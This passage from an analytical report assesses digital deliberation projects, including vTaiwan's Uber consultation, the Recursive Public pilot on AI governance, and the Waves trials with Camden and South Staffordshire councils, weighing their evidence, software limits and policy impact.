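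Tang's government used the same reasoning to keep vTaiwan to digital topics, where the people affected were likely to be online. Kao thought this was a mistake and wanted to try vTaiwan on pension and labour reform, to build its credibility with the wider public. The European Democracy Hub disagrees with Kao, arguing that for conflicts rooted in ideology and party "there is simply no technical solution". Neither side has much evidence. The closest thing to a test is the Join petition on caning drunk drivers and other offenders, on which more than 10,000 people voted. Polis revealed a third camp, which thought caning too mild, and the discussion still moved on to prevention. That is encouraging, but the petitioners and their opponents all wanted less drunk driving, whereas pension reform takes money from one group and leaves it with another.

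Finally, the process takes a lot of work, and g0v's volunteers did most of it unpaid. They now use language models to summarise opinions and draft reports. At one event they had a model tidy up participants' comments. It replaced a slang word for the people who withdraw money for fraud gangs with "basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused everyone. The volunteers still check everything by hand, which limits how much work the models save.

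### Agreement and what it leaves out

Tang's description of how people find common ground gives some reason to think that Polis favours bland statements. People start by trying to persuade their own side, but "if you abstract this out enough", Tang told the BBC team, the statement will appeal to the other side as well. Abstraction is an easy way to win agreement. One of the most popular statements in the Uber vote was that the government should set up a fair regulatory regime, which hardly anyone could oppose. But MIT Technology Review lists another from the same set, that drivers should be free to join several fleets and platforms, which a ministry could turn directly into a rule. Specific proposals can therefore win too, although the consensus score gives nobody a reason to prefer them.

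More was lost after the vote. Two moderators told Tseng that they focused on the statements both camps shared when they presented results to officials. One left out the minority group's opinions altogether. The other said that minority groups were represented, and that she dropped only what nearly everybody had rejected. Officials could thus come away with a list of agreed points and little idea of what each camp cared about most. The organisers chose this approach and have since reversed it. At their recent events, the volunteers select the most divisive statements for face-to-face discussion.

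Other criticisms concern the software. Moats and Tseng argue that Polis may hide varied views, like those within the two Uber camps, because it forces people into groups and counts votes without reading the words. Removing the reply button may also have drawbacks. Li Vigni cites research by some of Decidim's founders, who found that people respond to one another more when they can openly mark their disagreement. The founders had a product to defend, as do the developers of Polis, but their finding is a useful check on the assumption that replies only help trolls.

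The broadest evidence comes from *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. Gelauff found that three parties shape the result. Developers decide how many groups the software can report and which statements it shows first. Organisers write the opening statements, choose whom to invite, and accept or reject statements that participants add. Participants work within those limits and have access to fewer than half of the statements people wrote. They answer more statements when the list looks short enough to finish.

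Gelauff also found that nobody can reproduce the final groups from the exported votes. One reason is that the software builds each new grouping on the previous one, so the result depends on earlier groupings as well as on the votes. This matters because the consensus score depends on who is in which group. A losing side can recount the votes on any statement, but it can't recreate the groups that made one statement a point of consensus and another a point of division. This flaw is minor when a discussion only provides ideas to a ministry, but it would be serious if governments gave Polis results the kind of power that Hsu and Kao wanted.

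### Uber after the 2016 pledge

Supporters cite the Uber case most often, so it matters whether the agreement lasted. The European Democracy Hub writes that vTaiwan ended a six-year deadlock by legalising Uber with seven conditions. The six years must be a mistake, since Uber arrived in Taiwan only in 2013. Miller had used the same phrase about online alcohol sales. Later events also cast doubt on the claim that the dispute was over.

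In 2017 the transport ministry called for legislation that would make Uber, in Tseng's translation, "pay tax, take insurance, take control". Uber drivers and taxi drivers held a series of protests in Taipei over the rules in 2018 and 2019, three to four years after the consultation.

Tseng blames the ministry for picking out the anti-Uber parts of the consensus, and the organisers for hiding the disagreements. The criticism of the ministry is only partly fair. Tang had listed tax and insurance among the points that both camps accepted, so the ministry could take a hard line on them without breaking the agreement. Uber could cite the same agreement, as it had in 2015, to argue that people wanted new rules, so the agreement did not settle much between them.

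Tseng also thinks Taiwan missed a chance in the first two days of voting, when a shared concern for all drivers' right to earn a living came up before the map settled into two camps. Yet the proposal from those two days, that drivers should be able to work for more than one company, closely resembles a widely approved statement that MIT Technology Review lists from the end of the vote. The protests came even though the idea had survived. A fuller discussion of livelihoods might have produced better rules, but taxi drivers and Uber drivers would still have competed for the same passengers.

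## Miller's own trials: AI governance and English councils (2023 to 2026)

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required each team to involve at least 500 people and publish its findings by 20 October. The company cared more about finding better methods than about the answers, and did not intend the results to bind it, "at least for now". Miller joined one of the winning teams, although he had written in 2020 that vTaiwan's process had to be connected to power.

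### Recursive Public

The team came from Chatham House, a London think tank, the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, and vTaiwan itself. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), which Miller co-authored, argues that AI changes too fast for ordinary deliberation, which takes one issue to one group over one period and produces one result. It proposes "recursion", in which the results of each discussion, and any decisions that follow, become material for the next. For example, a large public vote might show that people disagree about facial recognition. A smaller group of experts and affected people could then work on that question, and the public could vote on their proposals. Language models would summarise each round for the next group.

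The team recruited three groups: 528 people internationally, 327 from a global youth network at Chatham House, and 212 in Taiwan, a total of 1,067. However, only "700+" took part in the online consultations. The international group voted on priorities for AI governance. The other two groups discussed how AI should handle subjects such as women's rights, where human rights can conflict with local culture or law.

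| Group | Topic | Statements | At least 70% agreed | At least 90% agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | Priorities for AI governance | 389 | 307 | 171 |
| Taiwan | Human rights and local differences | 75 | 43 | 2 |
| Youth | Human rights and local differences | 51 | 2 | 0 |

All three groups used Polis, but the international vote was so open-ended that the map showed no very distinct groups of people. The team therefore added Talk to the City, a tool from the AI Objectives Institute that groups ideas instead. It uses a language model to extract the arguments from the statements, turns each argument into a list of numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers, and uses those numbers to group the arguments.

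The analysts then looked at how much people agreed within each cluster. They found wide agreement on digital rights, the power of AI companies and the environmental costs of AI, and less on geopolitics and international governance. Even on those two topics, participants mostly rejected a world government or a global AI agency but wanted a permanent global forum. The tool gave two clusters nearly the same label, so an analyst renamed them "conservationism" and "techno-environmentalism". The team accepts that another analyst might have read the clusters differently.

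Clustering ideas is a sensible way to sort 389 statements, but it can't show whether opposing groups agree, which was the point of using Polis. The 70% figures also appear to count all voters together, so they measure overall popularity, not support across groups.

### Why the youth group agreed on so little

Devine and colleagues conclude that people agree about AI governance in general but may disagree about narrower decisions. Their examples support this. Participants backed legislation to ensure transparency by 75 votes to 6, but the statement they voted on left out what anyone would have to disclose. The youth group had to consider what ChatGPT should do in a country whose laws do not respect human rights, and any answer has drawbacks.

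However, the Taiwanese participants discussed much the same question as the youth group, and at least 70% of them agreed on 43 of their 75 statements, so the narrowness of the question can't explain the difference between the groups. The Taiwanese participants share a legal system and much of a culture, while the young people came from around the world, had only two days and didn't meet face to face.

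The team's counting method also makes the youth group look more divided than it was, because a statement that nearly everyone rejects counts as having very little agreement even though it shows a shared view. Young participants voted 207 to 55 against the idea that ChatGPT should answer differently on women's rights depending on the country, so 79% of those who took a side rejected it. They were more evenly split on whether AI tools in very religious countries should reflect those countries' religious traditions, with 144 in favour and 106 against.

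The team also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, summarise the youth debate, and reported that its summary closely matched the human ones. But the vote counts in Claude's summary are inconsistent. Its three themes have 203 "disagree" votes between them, while two of the statements it quotes have 195 and 207 each. Either the totals are wrong or they count something the team doesn't explain. A mistake like this would matter a great deal in a recursive process, because the next group would start from it.

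About 40 people met in person in Taiwan. Most agreed that AI companies should not decide whether an output is biased, but they argued over who should have the final say. They also agreed that users should be able to switch between kinds of output, but disagreed about whether a model should adapt to local norms at all.

The team acknowledges other limits. Participants selected themselves, and among the international group 52% worked in or around AI, 52% lived in the UK and about 65% were men. The team defends this by citing vTaiwan's aim of including all the relevant voices. That defence works better for Uber in Taipei, where organisers can list the drivers, passengers and companies involved, than for a technology that affects nearly everyone.

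The project hardly tested recursion. The authors say they would need a longer project to see how one process feeds into another. The second round was supposed to cover a contentious topic, but its question about rights and culture came almost word for word from the list OpenAI had published in May. Participants could set priorities in the first round but did not choose the subject of the second.

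### What OpenAI did with the results

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes the lessons from all ten projects. It lists Recursive Public as one of three processes designed to find proposals with strong support across polarised groups, and reports that its participants were wary of giving AI much influence over democratic institutions. OpenAI announced a new "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and run pilots with the grant winners' prototypes. It did not name any rule or model that had changed because of Recursive Public.

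The pilot may have helped persuade OpenAI to keep working on public input, but there is no sign that its participants changed how an AI system behaves. Devine and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They listed the lack of a firm decision at the end as a significant departure from vTaiwan, where the government at least took part. For a follow-up, they suggested bringing a few groups together around one concrete company decision and giving them limited power over it.

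Miller later contributed to a broader research agenda with 26 co-authors, including Tang and Christopher Small, who led the 2021 paper on Polis. In *AI and the future of digital public squares*, Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2026) discuss four uses of large language models. Collective dialogue systems let many people answer open questions and respond to one another's answers. Bridging systems promote posts that people on different sides support. With community moderation, users help decide what is acceptable, and proof-of-humanity systems let people show they are not bots. Goldberg and colleagues drew on input from more than 70 civil society experts and technologists. They warn that language models could also deepen social divisions, especially without proper governance. The article proposes research and does not test whether any of the four uses works.

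### Waves

Waves, which Miller co-directs, tries out collective dialogue with English councils. New Local's *Co-designing Waves* (2025) describes it as a €1 million project to make it "easier, quicker and cheaper" to gather views, discuss issues and reach consensus. Demos won the money in 2024 from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The coalition's seven members are the think tanks Demos and New Local, Camden Council in London, South Staffordshire Council, and the technology suppliers Remesh, PSi and CASM Technology. On his website, Miller says Waves aims to bring about major policy change and train 25 local governments to run it themselves.

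The process alternates between large and small groups. In the first phase, anyone in the area can contribute ideas. In the second, a panel that roughly mirrors the population learns about the subject and discusses the ideas. In the third, the wider public comments on the panel's work, and in the fourth, the panel finishes it. This addresses two weaknesses of a Polis vote, in which participants select themselves and may know little about the topic. New Local thought it also created a new problem, because most residents would have little or no say in a policy that affects them.

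Camden was the first council to hold a trial. Its subject was adult social care, the support councils arrange for adults who need help because of age, illness or disability. At the launch, Camden Council (2025) promised to use "the power of AI" to give thousands of residents a chance to shape decisions. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) is an unusually frank account of what followed.

| Phase | Dates | Residents | Main tools | Result |
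|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September to October 2025 | Over 1,200 | Remesh | 2,235 priorities, grouped into 10 themes |
| 2 | November to December 2025 | 41 | Zoom, PSi | Ranked themes and 71 ideas for action |
| 3 | January to February 2026 | Over 550 | Remesh | Comments for the panel |
| 4 | February to March 2026 | 30 | Zoom | Expectations of five groups, including the council |

### Who took part in Camden

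The council advertised on bus shelters, in a local newspaper and in its phone hold message. It emailed tenants and leaseholders, offered a £1,000 prize draw and arranged help in libraries and community centres. In the first phase, 59% of participants had never taken part in a council decision, and 64% had never drawn on care. These are good results given that many people ignore care until they need it. But the council gives no comparable figure for its ordinary consultations, so it is hard to tell how many more newcomers Waves attracted.

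Only 29% of first-phase participants were men, although the council had specifically tried to recruit them. The share rose to 31% in the third phase. Of the 1,123 people who started the third-phase survey, 564 completed it.

The Sortition Foundation, which selects people by lottery, invited 50 residents to the panel, and 41 came. The council paid them the London Living Wage. The panel was broadly representative of Camden demographically, but the foundation drew it from nearly 800 people who had answered the first survey and asked to do more. Its members were probably more interested in social care, or in politics, than their neighbours. Eleven of the 41 did not return for the last phase, and the council chose not to replace them because newcomers would have missed the earlier sessions.

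### The technology in practice

On Remesh, residents wrote what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed care, then agreed or disagreed with randomly selected answers from other people. Nobody could vote on all 2,235 answers, so the software predicts how each person would have voted on the rest to find areas of consensus. Camden decided not to use these predictions because it had technical questions that the company had not resolved. The project team grouped the answers into themes instead.

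According to Miller's website, Waves uses "bridge-based ranking" to find common ground between polarised audiences, and the prediction feature was the obvious place to use it in Camden. Later votes only counted support within the panel. Camden therefore tested outreach and deliberation much more than it tested the idea that had drawn Miller to Polis.

PSi puts people into small audio discussions, has them vote and carries the most popular ideas into the next round. The coalition hoped PSi would reduce the need for facilitators, who account for a large part of the cost of deliberation. It worked tolerably for ranking the ten themes. The panel then used it on 71 ideas, in four ten-minute rounds. Participants saw only some of the ideas, and the software dropped the least popular after every round. The council concluded that the ranking "lacked sufficient rigor", that staff still had to facilitate,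 and that PSi was not fit for its purpose. The last phase used only Zoom and its ordinary polls.

Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* is more favourable to PSi. It reports that some groups sat in silence at first and then got better at running their own discussions. Across the sessions, 83% to 93% of participants felt they had opportunities to share their views. Yet one participant reported that two others in the group "hardly said a word", and several found ten to fifteen minutes too long, a complaint that is rare with a trained facilitator. Demos considers the question of working without facilitators unsettled, but it answers yes to its main question, whether AI-powered tools can help deliberation grow. Camden's experience so far doesn't justify that confidence.

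CASM Technology supplied KnowMore, a tool that answers questions from a fixed set of trusted documents and cites them. Hardly anyone used it. Some panellists said they had no time or forgot about it, and others didn't find it useful or were unsure how to use it. CASM Technology shares its initials with Miller's Centre for the Analysis of Social Media. His website's description of Waves doesn't say whether he has a personal connection with the firm, which readers would need to know when he reports on the trial.

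It is also unclear whether Waves is cheaper than other methods. Camden had a delivery budget of £31,500, or about £21 for each of the 1,500 or so residents who took part. But this leaves out evaluation and the time of staff at Camden and Demos, who did much of the work the software was supposed to save.

### What the panel agreed and what the cabinet did

Over 12 hours in the final phase, the panel wrote expectations of individuals, communities, care workers, the council and central government. It set the threshold for consensus at 73%, or 22 of 30 people. Support for the five sets of expectations ranged from 83% to 97%, or 25 to 29 people.

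Some expectations, such as treating neighbours with respect, are hard to oppose, but others are more demanding. The panel wanted residents to help choose and evaluate care companies, and care workers to earn enough to live in the area where they work. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), the companion report on the findings, acknowledges that some groups ran out of time and left tensions unresolved. The panel's highest-ranked idea in the second phase had been for the council to provide more care itself instead of paying companies. The final expectations of the council don't include this, only that it check the quality of the organisations it hires. Because the earlier ranking was rushed, it is hard to tell whether the panel changed its mind or the idea got lost.

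The cabinet received the results on 6 July 2026, in a paper also called *We Care* (2026). According to the paper, the cabinet only had to note the findings and did not need to make a formal decision. Most of the residents' ideas were things the council already did, and its officers took this as a sign that it needed to explain its services better. They promised clearer information about care from that summer, an autumn meeting to tell participants what had happened, and a new care strategy for approval in 2027. Any spending on new services would need a separate business case.

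The resolution, published in opengovernment.network's *We Care* (2026), noted the findings, backed a plan to promote them nationally and recommended a debate in the full council. This falls well short of the major policy change that Miller wants from Waves, although the 2027 strategy could still bring one. The process did affect some participants. Of the final panel, 83% said their view of their own role in social care had changed a lot, and one person began campaigning for free public transport for care workers.

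Camden, Demos and New Local, all members of the coalition, wrote the published assessments of Waves. Camden's criticism of the software is fairly credible, because the council did not choose the tools and was reporting problems in its own project. Its claims about the value of the process need more caution, because they rest largely on surveys of participants and nobody ran a conventional consultation alongside Waves for comparison. Camden still prefers in-person or hybrid methods to fully digital ones. Its officers credited the high turnout to active outreach and trusted community groups, and wrote that technology alone does not guarantee it.

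### South Staffordshire's local plan

The second trial is about where homes, jobs and services should go in South Staffordshire up to 2045. More than 1,200 people cast over 70,000 votes on nearly 400 statements in the first phase, according to Perton Parish Council's *Shaping South Staffordshire*. That is about 58 votes per person, roughly twice the average in Taiwan's Uber consultation, so there should be enough data to look for agreement between opposing groups. Panel members who attended every session would receive £250.

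This trial is more closely linked to a decision than Camden's, because the council has to produce a local plan and says residents' ideas will directly inform it. But residents can't change some of the most important choices. South Staffordshire Council's *Shaping South Staffordshire* explains that national policy requires the district to plan for around 12,000 homes. Residents can influence where the homes go and what comes with them, but they can't reduce the number.

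The third phase, originally planned for July and August 2026, slipped to 20 August to 13 September. The council scheduled the panel's last discussions for 3 to 10 October and has not listed any final priorities on the project page.
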